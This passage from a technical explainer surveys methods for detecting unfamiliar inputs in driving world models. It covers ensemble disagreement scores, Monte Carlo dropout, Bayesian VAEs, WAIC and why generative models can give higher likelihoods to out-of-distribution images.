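The geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence gets round the mixture in another way. It multiplies the members' densities, takes the K-th root and rescales the result to a proper distribution G. For Gaussian members, G is also Gaussian, and its inverse variance is the average of the members' inverse variances, so confident members count for more. One form of the score is the average distance from the members to this pool:

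GJS = (1/K) Σₖ KL( fₖ ‖ G )

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used a geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence to score disagreement among five external predictors on an RSSM. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) used the same geometric pool but swapped the arguments of the KL divergence. The resulting score equals the members' average log loss (the negative log-probability of what happened) minus the pooled forecast's log loss.

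The gap forecasts show how much the choice matters. The third row below keeps the crane's means but gives every member a variance of 100 m², or a standard deviation of 10 m. All three scores here divide by K.

| Forecast | Variance of means | Jensen-Rényi | Geometric Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van, member variance 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crane, member variance 1 | 14.8 | 1.31 | 7.4 |
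| Crane's means, member variance 100 | 14.8 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When ensemble members expect outcomes to vary by 10 m, differences of a few metres between their means are weak evidence of unfamiliarity. At busy junctions, noisy data can leave the means several metres apart even after a lot of training. The variance of the means would raise an alarm there, but the two divergences would not. Rescaling a latent coordinate also leaves the divergences unchanged, which is useful because latent coordinates have no natural units. Seo and colleagues found that the Jensen-Rényi score worked best overall in their car test.

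However, the divergences rely on the predicted variances, which are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes. If every member predicted a variance of 100 for a crane it had never seen, the alarm would not go off. The Jensen-Rényi score also cannot exceed ln K when the variances are equal, or 1.61 nats for five members, so it barely distinguishes large disagreement from extreme disagreement. When the variances are very unequal, the score can be negative. Two members with means far apart, one with a standard deviation 20 times the other's, score about −0.16 nats, which is lower than two identical members would score. An engineer who uses this score should check how much the predicted variances differ between members.

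### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at every step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network K times with different units missing, and treat the K outputs like the predictions of an ensemble. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the theoretical case for this in 2016, showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the weights.

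With dropout, developers train and store only one network, whereas an ordinary ensemble requires K networks. But prediction takes more computation. With ten samples per step, a 15-step rollout takes 150 passes instead of 15, each through the full transition model rather than a small external predictor. The world model must also train with dropout from the start, although Becker and Neumann found that adding dropout to an RSSM changed its returns little on average.

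The meaning of the resulting spread is less clear than its cost. Consider a single output that adds up weighted inputs wᵢxᵢ. If dropout removes each input with probability p and scales up the remaining ones to compensate, the variance of the output is

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ (wᵢxᵢ)²

The number of recordings does not appear in this formula, so more data changes the spread only by changing the weights. With the same weights, raising the dropout rate p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the spread nine times as large. Deep networks are more complicated, but their spread also depends on a dropout rate that the developer chooses. Dropout and ensembles both infer unfamiliarity from how predictions vary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that neither method explicitly compares an input with the training data.

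### A policy trained on highway recordings

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, used Monte Carlo dropout to train a driving policy entirely from recordings. The recordings came from cameras on a 30-storey building beside Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They last 45 minutes and contain 5,596 vehicle trajectories with about two million transitions. For each vehicle, the researchers drew a small overhead map of the lanes and neighbouring cars, and added the vehicle's position and velocity.

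The forward model receives the last 20 states, an action (acceleration and change of direction) and a random latent variable, and it predicts the next state. During training, a second network receives the true next state and outputs a distribution for the latent variable. A KL penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed standard Gaussian. The model is therefore variational, but unlike an RSSM, it does not learn to predict the latent variable from the past. The variable represents whatever the past and the action do not determine, such as another driver's decision to change lanes.

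The latent variable can also capture effects of the action, which makes the model respond too weakly to steering and braking. To discourage this, one version of the model sometimes drew the variable from the fixed Gaussian during training, so that the variable carried no information about the true outcome.

The policy then learned inside the frozen model. It minimised a driving cost, which penalised closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings, plus 0.5 times an uncertainty cost:

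U = Σⱼ Var( predicted value of output j across K dropout masks )

All K masks were used with the same latent variable, so random traffic behaviour could not create differences between the predictions, and the variance reflected uncertainty about the weights. Predictions normally become less certain further into a rollout, so Henaff and colleagues subtracted the average uncertainty on training data at the same step and divided by its standard deviation. They set values below the average to zero.

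In the test, the policy drove one car through recorded traffic from trajectories that neither the model nor the policy had trained on. It succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty cost, latent variable sometimes drawn from the fixed Gaussian | 74.8% |
| Uncertainty cost, ordinary latent variable | 71.8% |
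| Uncertainty cost, no latent variable | 69.1% |
| No uncertainty cost, with or without a latent variable | 0% |
| Imitation of single recorded actions | 7.3% |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% |

Policies trained without the uncertainty cost learned actions that the model wrongly predicted were safe. In a comparison of two individual policies, the one trained without the uncertainty cost had a lower predicted driving cost (0.05, against 0.13 for the one trained with it) but a much higher uncertainty (1,081.2 against 0.4). It never completed the route, while the policy trained with the uncertainty cost completed it 73.5% of the time.

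The experiment shows that dropout variance can keep a policy away from a model's worst errors, but it is weaker evidence that the variance can flag unfamiliar situations. Optimisation had pushed the unpenalised policy into extreme states, and a real crane or a wet road may raise the variance much less. Henaff and colleagues did not measure how well the score separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. Part of the benefit may also come from staying close to the recordings. A policy that learned to reproduce whole recorded trajectories through the model, with no uncertainty penalty, succeeded 63.7% of the time when the model had no latent variable. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths without reacting to the test car, which probably made the task harder than real traffic.

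Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used an ensemble to decide how long an imagined drive should last. Five models predicted a simplified image of the surroundings and the car's own motion. The length of each rollout was

k = k_base − ω · total variance

where k_base and ω are constants. With illustrative values of 10 steps and 0.5, the van's total variance of 1.02 would allow a rollout of about nine steps, and the crane's 15.8 about two. The members had fixed variances, so the aleatoric part was constant and only disagreement could shorten a rollout. In recent work on motorway merging, Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, also cut rollouts short when the members disagree, and lower the predicted rewards as well. Like Henaff and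 colleagues, both teams use uncertainty to protect a policy while it learns, which does not require a threshold for warning a moving car.

### When the members are wrong together

Members that share the same error do not disagree about it. Suppose the five predictions for the van were all close to 20 m but the true gap turned out to be 12 m. For squared error, the following identity is exact:

average error of the members = variance of the means + error of the averaged forecast

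64.02 = 0.02 + 64

The ensemble can measure only the 0.02. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive the corresponding identity for log loss and call the two parts visible and invisible uncertainty.

Shared errors are likely because the ensemble members have the same training data and usually the same architecture. If every crane in the recordings drove straight ahead, each member will learn that cranes always do. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a severe case in networks that process data from connected points, such as road sensors. The members barely disagreed even when a shift in the inputs increased their errors, and combining them improved the log loss by less than 3%.

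In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that disagreement can fail completely to detect ignorance. As a driving example, suppose all recordings come from dry roads, and a hidden fact, equally likely to be true or false, decides whether the car will skid on ice. No amount of dry-road data reveals this fact, but one observation on ice would. If every ensemble member learns the best available forecast, each will predict a 50% chance of skidding. The members then agree perfectly, so the variance split labels all of the uncertainty aleatoric.

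Young also analyses models that fit one fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to ordinary ensemble training. There, the variance between members on a new input x is

α² ‖P x‖²

where α sets the size of the random starting weights and P keeps the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. Training never adjusts the weights along those directions, so their random starting values remain. The developer can make the disagreement as large or small as desired by changing α, without any change in what the data reveal.

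Despite this result, disagreement may still be useful as an alarm. In the formula, α is the same for every input, so changing it rescales all the scores but leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The score is also zero for inputs that lie entirely in directions the training data covered. The absolute value of the disagreement is a poor guide to the probability of error, but its ranking can still separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones once a threshold has been set using held-out data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found some support for this in ensembles of language models, whose members disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text.

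More varied members would share fewer errors, but encouraging variety can make each member worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested a penalty that encouraged members to differ, disagreement rose mostly for this reason. Sharing training or weights between members saves computation but can reduce disagreement. Models that split from a common parent halfway through training showed about 63% less disagreement than fully separate ones. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a method whose members share most of their weights, and found almost no disagreement between them on handwritten digits. On photographs, the method's accuracy and calibration were close to those of a single network.

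### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, observed that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes also when there was little training data. One would expect the opposite, with disagreement high when a network has many parameters and few examples to determine them.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes the explanation that a wide network may behave like an average of many smaller networks inside it. An average varies less than the individual values in it. If each of the five ensemble members in the crane example were the average of ten independent networks, the expected variance between members would fall from 14.8 to 1.48 without any new information about cranes.

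Kirsch demonstrated the averaging effect with 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Grouping them into larger sub-ensembles reduced the disagreement between groups on pictures of house numbers, which none of the classifiers had seen in training. The AUROC for detecting these pictures also fell modestly, but enough to cancel the advantage over simpler methods. In a second experiment, widening networks trained on handwritten digits reduced disagreement on both familiar digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed similar.

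The AUROC for detecting clothing nevertheless rose slightly in that second experiment. Lower scores for every input do not reduce the AUROC if unfamiliar inputs still score higher than familiar ones, but an alarm with an old threshold would stop sounding, so developers would have to reset the threshold whenever they enlarged the model. However, Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection performance fell markedly when they trained similar networks on photographs.

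The hidden variety may also be recoverable. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network trained on digits by searching for different subsets of its weights that still performed well. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. Results from large pretrained vision models were mixed, and Kirsch notes that successful extraction does not prove the explanation.

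Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that making a language model ten times larger reduced disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The estimated shared error fell even faster in all six series they fitted. Ensembles of larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement captures a larger share of their epistemic uncertainty. The exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is, and driving models may scale differently. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still treats full ensembles as the standard for quality and leaves open whether the collapse can be counteracted without the computation they require.

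An advantage of an external latent ensemble is that its predictors are small and need not grow with the world model. This may preserve some disagreement between them, although predictors that are too small will also make shared errors.

### Whose ignorance an external ensemble measures

A car plans with the world model's transition model, but the external predictors are separate networks trained with a different objective. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these predictors may not faithfully capture the world model's true uncertainty. The five predictors might agree that braking on a damp road takes 30 m while the transition model predicts 20 m. They might also disagree about a crane that the transition model happens to predict correctly.

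The main defence of the external ensemble is that it learned from the same recordings as the transition model. If the recordings contain no cranes, neither the transition model nor the predictors have learned how cranes move. The ensemble is therefore better understood as a measure of how well the data covered this combination of latent state and action than as an estimate of the transition model's error. Measuring the distance between the transition model's forecast and the ensemble's average would add a direct check and reveal the 10 m difference on the damp road. Berger and colleagues report that ensembles of this type capture uncertainty about single steps, although the signal can fade over long rollouts.

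Building the ensemble into the world model would answer the objection more fully, but it is difficult because several transition models would have to learn from latent states that are still changing. Earlier systems dealt with this by choosing one member at random at each training step. Seo and colleagues found that this weakened the latent representation and made the uncertainty less reliable. In their simulated-car test, the resulting safety monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 with built-in members and 0.93 with external ones, using the variance of the means as the score in both cases. That difference is small and comes from a simple environment, so it doesn't establish which approach is better for driving. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the problem because it perturbs the network that makes the predictions, but its spread depends on the chosen dropout rate.

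None of these methods can detect a difference that the latent state does not contain. If the embedding model gives a crane the same latent state as a lorry, the predictions may all agree because they correctly describe how a lorry would move, even though the vehicle is a crane.

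## Measuring uncertainty in the embedding model

An embedding model may hide a much larger difference than the one between a crane and a lorry. Suppose an overturned lorry lies across a motorway with its pale roof towards the traffic, and the training recordings contain nothing like it. Five transition networks forecast the probability that the lane will stay clear for the next second. How much they disagree depends on where the embedding model places the image.

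| Latent state of the lorry image | The five forecasts | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the states of empty roads | 0.97, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.00006 |
| Far from every training state | 0.97, 0.60, 0.15, 0.88, 0.40 | 0.09 |

In the top row, the networks' forecasts agree because they are right for an empty road. A planner using the same latent state would keep the car's speed unchanged. The KL divergence between the embedding and transition models also stays low, because the transition model predicted an empty road and the embedding model encodes one. The main remaining clue is the mismatch between the camera image and the empty road that the decoder reconstructs.

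Training does little to prevent such a collapse. The embedding model has to compress its input, and preserving a distinction lowers the loss only if it helps to reconstruct or predict recorded images. The KL penalty discourages encoding details that the transition model could not predict, such as the many details of an overturned lorry. In an RSSM, the embedding model also receives the memory, which still represents the empty road of the past few seconds.

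### What the embedding model's variance means

The ELBO is highest when the embedding model outputs the exact distribution over latent states that could have produced the image. The variance of that distribution therefore represents how ambiguous the image is. For example, the distribution should be narrow when a van is in clear view and wide when a hedge hides half of it, because several positions of the van then fit the image.

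Even a perfect embedding model need not widen this distribution for a strange input. Take one latent variable z with a standard Gaussian distribution and a one-pixel image x = 2z + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of z given x has a mean of 0.4x and a variance of 0.2. The variance is therefore the same for an ordinary pixel value of 1 as for a value of 50, which is 22 standard deviations from the average.

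In this linear example, the mean at least moves far outside its usual range. A neural network's mean is not guaranteed to do so, and for an unfamiliar image it may fall among familiar states. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) warn in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single encoder will not generalise to unfamiliar inputs and will give confidently wrong latent states.

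Some researchers nevertheless treat the encoder's spread as epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Autoencoder for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of brain scans, estimates this uncertainty by drawing several latent states from one encoder's output. As with futures sampled from a single world model, the spread of these samples reflects only how ambiguous the scan is according to that one network.

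### Bayesian variational autoencoders

Most research on this problem uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), a single-image relative of the variational world model. A VAE has an encoder, which corresponds to the embedding model, and a decoder. It has no memory or actions. Instead of a transition model, it uses a distribution, often a standard Gaussian, that does not depend on the past.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato replaced the single set of weights with M sets that each fit the training data. They sampled these sets with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds momentum and random noise to training so that the weights keep moving among good solutions. They saved the weights after every pass through the data and discarded those from an initial warm-up. One version has a single encoder and M decoders, while the other also samples the encoder, giving M encoder-decoder pairs.

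Each sampled model m, with weights θₘ, then gives the image a likelihood. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all latent states, so they drew L states from the encoder's output q and corrected for having drawn them there:

p(x | θₘ) ≈ (1/L) Σₗ p(x | zₗ, θₘ) p(zₗ) / q(zₗ | x)

The disagreement score compares these likelihoods across the models:

D(x) = 1 / Σₘ wₘ², where wₘ = p(x | θₘ) / Σⱼ p(x | θⱼ)

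D equals M when all models give the image the same likelihood and is close to 1 when one model's likelihood is much larger than the rest, so a low D should flag the image as unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, wₘ is also the probability that model m would have if the image were added to the training set. A low D therefore means that adding this one image would greatly change which network weights seem plausible.

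The scores were tested on small images, with one dataset treated as familiar and another as unfamiliar. In the hardest test, the VAE trained on eight types of clothing and had to flag two others. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Clothing familiar, digits unfamiliar | House numbers familiar, photographs unfamiliar | Two types of clothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from one VAE | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
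| D, one encoder and many decoders | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| D, many encoders and decoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |

The gain was much smaller in the right-hand column, which is the closest to driving because an unfamiliar driving scene usually consists mostly of familiar things. Sampling encoders as well as decoders made little difference in any test.

*Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) trains several decoders on one encoder, on the grounds that the encoder is only a tool for inference and not part of the model. The ensemble's uncertainty generally grows with distance from the latent states of the training data. That reasoning suits a model meant to describe or generate data, but a car acts on the encoder's output, so a wrong latent state matters however good the decoders are. Distance in latent space would also miss a lorry whose latent state lies among those of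 empty roads, as would the density estimates on latent states considered for UNISafe.

D can sometimes catch this case even with one encoder, because it uses the image as well as the latent state. Consider two decoders with a fixed variance of one per pixel, as in the 2018 RSSM. For the same latent state, one redraws the image as μ and the other as μ + δ. With r = x − μ for the mismatch between the camera image and the first redrawing, their log-likelihoods differ by

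ln p₁(x) − ln p₂(x) = ½ ‖δ‖² − r · δ

Both decoders may output an empty road with only slightly different shading. On a real empty road, r is small and the log-likelihoods differ little. When a lorry fills the view, r is large, and the same difference in shading can change the log-likelihoods by many nats. The score therefore depends partly on reconstruction error, not only on uncertainty about the weights. Like that error, it barely changes for a lorry that is still far away.

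### Ensembles of generative models and WAIC

Ensembles are the alternative to sampling weights within one training run. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five generative models and combined their likelihoods in the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion:

WAIC(x) = average of ln p(x | θₘ) − variance of ln p(x | θₘ)

A low value marks an unfamiliar image. The variance term lowers the value for images whose likelihood varies widely between models. The method requires five full training runs and five likelihood calculations per image.

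Glow transforms an image step by step into Gaussian noise and can compute the image's likelihood exactly. When trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, it gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its training images, so the likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.075 for detecting house numbers. Using WAIC instead raised the AUROC to 1.00. For VAEs trained on images of clothing, WAIC raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.42 to 0.77. But WAIC scored only 0.50, no better than chance, on photographs flipped top to bottom. Flipping a whole photograph changes it more than overturning one lorry in an otherwise normal scene would, so WAIC might miss the lorry too.

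Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked. In a small test with Gaussian models, WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre of the distribution, where almost no data lies in high dimensions. It should therefore have failed on images of house numbers, which Glow places closer to the centre than the photographs it was trained on. They suggested that the likelihoods of house-number images may be especially sensitive to a model's random initialization.

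Later results were much worse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports a failed attempt to replicate WAIC's performance. In Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's tests, five VAEs combined by WAIC scored 0.541, 0.293 and 0.446 on the three tasks in the table above, lower than the likelihood from a single VAE on every task.

An invented example shows how WAIC can fail while the models disagree. The log-likelihoods are in nats.

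| Image | Log-likelihoods from five models | D | Standard deviation | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −3000.0, −3000.1, −3000.2, −3000.1, −3000.3 | 4.95 | 0.11 | −3,000 |
| Strange | −2000, −2004, −2007, −2009, −2012 | 1.04 | 4.6 | −2,028 |
| Strange, more disagreement | −2000, −2040, −2070, −2090, −2120 | 1.00 | 46 | −4,194 |

In the middle row, the average log-likelihood is about 1,000 nats higher than for the familiar image, much as Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Subtracting a variance of 21 barely changes the score, so WAIC rates this strange image as the most familiar of the three. D flags both strange images but barely distinguishes them, because it is already close to its minimum when the models differ by a few nats. The standard deviation of the log-likelihoods keeps rising as the models differ more.

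Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, found this pattern in real data. They sampled 200 decoders for one encoder and tested each pair of datasets in both directions, because a score can look good in one direction by luck. The table gives the AUROC. Every column except the last uses the same sampling method as Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato.

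| Familiar / unfamiliar | Average likelihood | WAIC | D | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Clothing / digits | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Photographs / house numbers | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| House numbers / photographs | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Someone who tested only the top row would conclude that every score works. Glazunov and Zarras attribute WAIC's weakness to the same cause as in the invented example, which is that likelihoods vary more between images than between models, so the average outweighs the disagreement between models.

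SWAG samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights that ordinary training passes through, which adds almost nothing to the training time. But with SWAG the standard deviation was much less reliable, and it ranked most images of digits, which were unfamiliar, as more familiar than the clothing. Training with the better sampling methods took much longer than training an ordinary VAE, in one case up to five times as long, whereas Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had expected little extra computation. Computing the score is also demanding. With 200 decoders and a camera that delivers ten images a second, a car would need 2,000 decodings a second for each latent sample.

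The good results may not carry over to realistic images. Raya's (2020) master's thesis, *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, compared a Bayesian VAE with an ensemble of five VAEs. On artificial data with 784 dimensions, both methods reached an AUROC of 0.85 using the standard deviation of the likelihoods. Both also improved on a single VAE in simple image tasks. Neither scaled to microscope images, where models trained on healthy tissue had to flag tumours. In some cases the models disagreed as much about familiar images as about unfamiliar ones. A method that instead measured how common several of the model's statistics were in the training data reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the tumours.

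Storage, at least, is becoming less of an obstacle. A standard Bayesian layer stores a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles its size. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) builds time-series encoders that take less storage than ordinary ones. Each weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, and only these have uncertain entries. For example, a 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 entries. Two factors of width 16 have 16,384 entries in total, so storing a mean and a spread for each takes 32,768 numbers, an eighth of the original. The smaller size does not make the uncertainty more accurate, however, and Fellaji and Pennerath were also studying Bayesian networks when they found that epistemic uncertainty can collapse in large models.

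### An autoencoder joined to a recurrent network

In a world model, the transition model must also be able to use the embedding model's output, and single-image tests cannot show whether it can. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) studied a fluid-flow system with the same outline as a world model. An autoencoder compresses the velocities in a small box of fluid into a latent state of 256 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next latent state. The system is meant to replace compute-intensive simulations of individual molecules. It has no actions, and the autoencoder is trained before the recurrent network.

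The training data came from the swirls that form behind a cylinder in a stream. Ebert and colleagues tested three unfamiliar inputs: the same stream in a region where the swirls die away, a steady flow between two plates, and random noise. They compared five ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty:

- an ensemble of six networks
- a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data in latent space
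- evidential learning, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained values of up to 30 weights in the last layer

They tried all five on the autoencoder alone and the most promising three on the full system. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Part tested | Fading swirls | Flow between plates | Noise |
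|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | autoencoder | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | autoencoder | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential learning | autoencoder | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | autoencoder | 0.485 | below 0.05 | 0.683 |
| Ensemble | full system | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | full system | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
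| Evidential learning | full system | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

The ensemble performed very well on the autoencoder, but on the full system it was close to guessing for two of the three inputs. Ebert and colleagues attribute the poor results to how they trained the ensemble. All the recurrent networks learned from the latent states of a single autoencoder, but the ensemble then paired them with different autoencoders, whose latent coordinates have different meanings. Most pairs were therefore mismatched, so their predictions could differ even for familiar flow. They suggest that training each recurrent network with its own autoencoder would probably help, but they have not tried it.

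A developer therefore cannot train five embedding models separately and connect them to one transition model in an RSSM. Either each embedding model needs its own transition model, which multiplies the computation, or all five must learn the same coordinates. To get shared coordinates, the developer could, for instance, freeze the world model and train four more embedding models to reproduce the original's output on the recordings. The five outputs should be similar for familiar images and might differ for the lorry.

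The Gaussian process's perfect scores probably overstate how well it works, because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings to separate familiar from unfamiliar data as clearly as possible. With a single training point, unit signal variance and no noise, its uncertainty at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale that the developer chooses. At their setting of 10, this gives 0.01 at a distance of 1 and 0.63 at a distance of 10. The method also worked because the autoencoder had placed the unfamiliar flows away from the training data. If it had placed them among the training states, the Gaussian process would have classified them as familiar. The Gaussian process may also wrongly flag an input that is far from the training data but easy to predict, such as the steady flow between plates.

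The poor result for dropout may be due more to its settings than to the method. The dropout rate was only 0.001, chosen to protect accuracy, so repeated runs switched off very few units.

### Keeping different inputs apart

If collapse hides unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to train the model to keep different inputs apart in latent space. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for actions, which enter through the transition model. They trained DreamerV3 on collision-free drives of a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. In these recordings, steering hardly varied near the obstacle because most other choices would have caused a crash. The model therefore learned to respond too weakly to steering there, and it made similar predictions for dangerous and safe actions. In some cases, ensemble disagreement even fell as steering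 moved further from the recorded actions.

A small calculation similar to their proof shows why a detector misses this. Suppose a change in steering moves the true next latent state by at least 1 but moves the predicted one by at most 0.2. If the prediction was exact before the change, its error is now at least 0.8. A detector that uses only the predicted state can measure a shift of at most 0.2, so it won't flag the change if its threshold permits a shift of that size.

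Their remedy adds a penalty during training:

penalty = average of max(0, g − ‖∂ẑ/∂u‖²)

Here ẑ is the predicted latent state, u is the action and g is a minimum sensitivity. The penalty applies only where the data has good coverage, because forcing a strong response elsewhere could amplify errors. Yu and colleagues then used each detector to block suspicious actions from a random policy. Over 200 simulated trials, the share of safe drives rose from 38% to 44% with ensemble disagreement, and from 60% to 80% with a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples. Over 50 trials on a real robot, the share of safe drives with the ensemble rose from 15% to 75%.

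The same penalty would be harder to apply to the embedding model. A change in steering should nearly always change the next state, but many changes in an image, such as shadows, raindrops or the colour of a van, should not affect the embedding. An embedding model that responded to every pixel would no longer compress anything. Someone has to specify which differences count, as Li and colleagues did by adding outputs for lane edges and neighbouring vehicles. This protects only the specified quantities, so it would help with an overturned lorry only if the labels treat it as a vehicle. Yu and colleagues leave unfamiliar images as an open problem. They suspect that changes in the scene contributed to the ensemble's frequent interventions on the real robot, where it rejected 59% of the proposed actions.

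## Why a high likelihood does not mean a familiar input

An embedding model might give an overturned lorry the same latent state as an empty road. One alternative is to judge the image itself. A generative model learns which images are probable, so it could be used to flag images it assigns a low likelihood. Christopher Bishop suggested this safeguard for neural networks in 1994, long before anyone could train a good model of photographs.

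Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on modern models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the likelihood it assigned to SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood divided by the 3,072 values in each image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

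| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs held out | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

The house-number images scored 1.075 bits per value higher than the held-out photographs, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted upwards, so the gap did not come from a few odd images.

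The same reversal appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a VAE. Models trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and a Glow trained on faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. A Glow trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to photographs, so the reversal does not occur in both directions. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged.

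### A perfect model has the same problem

Even a model that fits its training data exactly can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a training image follows a standard Gaussian distribution, independently of the others, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The log-likelihood of one value x is −½ ln(2π) − ½x². The average of x² is 1 in the training data, but 0.25 in data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average log-likelihood of the second dataset is therefore higher by ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 nats per value, or 1,152 nats per image.

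Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a general formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. With P for the familiar distribution, Q for the unfamiliar one, p for the model and H for entropy,

average of ln p under P − average of ln p under Q = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

In the Gaussian example, KL(Q ‖ p) contributes 0.318 nats per value in favour of the familiar data, and KL(P ‖ p) is zero because the model matches P exactly. The entropy difference contributes 0.693 nats in favour of Q, which leaves −0.375 nats. So a model can give Q a higher likelihood than the familiar data, even though the KL terms favour the familiar data, if Q is much less varied.

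Nalisnick and colleagues found this pattern in their photographs. The house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 images but vary less in all three colour channels, so they write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever weights training produces. When they moved the pixel values of both datasets closer to middle grey, the likelihoods rose.

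A model can assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers yet never generate one, because likelihood here is a density, and the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. A standard Gaussian over 3,072 values is densest at its centre, but almost no volume lies near the centre, so nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from it. Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set, defined as the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the model's entropy.

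The log-likelihoods of samples from this Gaussian have a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The data with half the spread scores 1,152 nats, or 29 standard deviations, above the samples' average. A threshold that rejects only low values would accept it.

### Simple images and small details

Low variance is one way for an image to be simple. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that simplicity explains most of the differences in likelihood between datasets. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave single-colour images the highest likelihood, followed by drawings and digits on plain backgrounds, and gave random noise the lowest. Serrà and colleagues then averaged the pixels of the noise images in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every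 step.

The size of the image file after lossless compression served as the measure of complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the likelihood was below −0.9 across all datasets. Ranking images from smallest to largest file would therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them from most to least likely, including the same mistakes.

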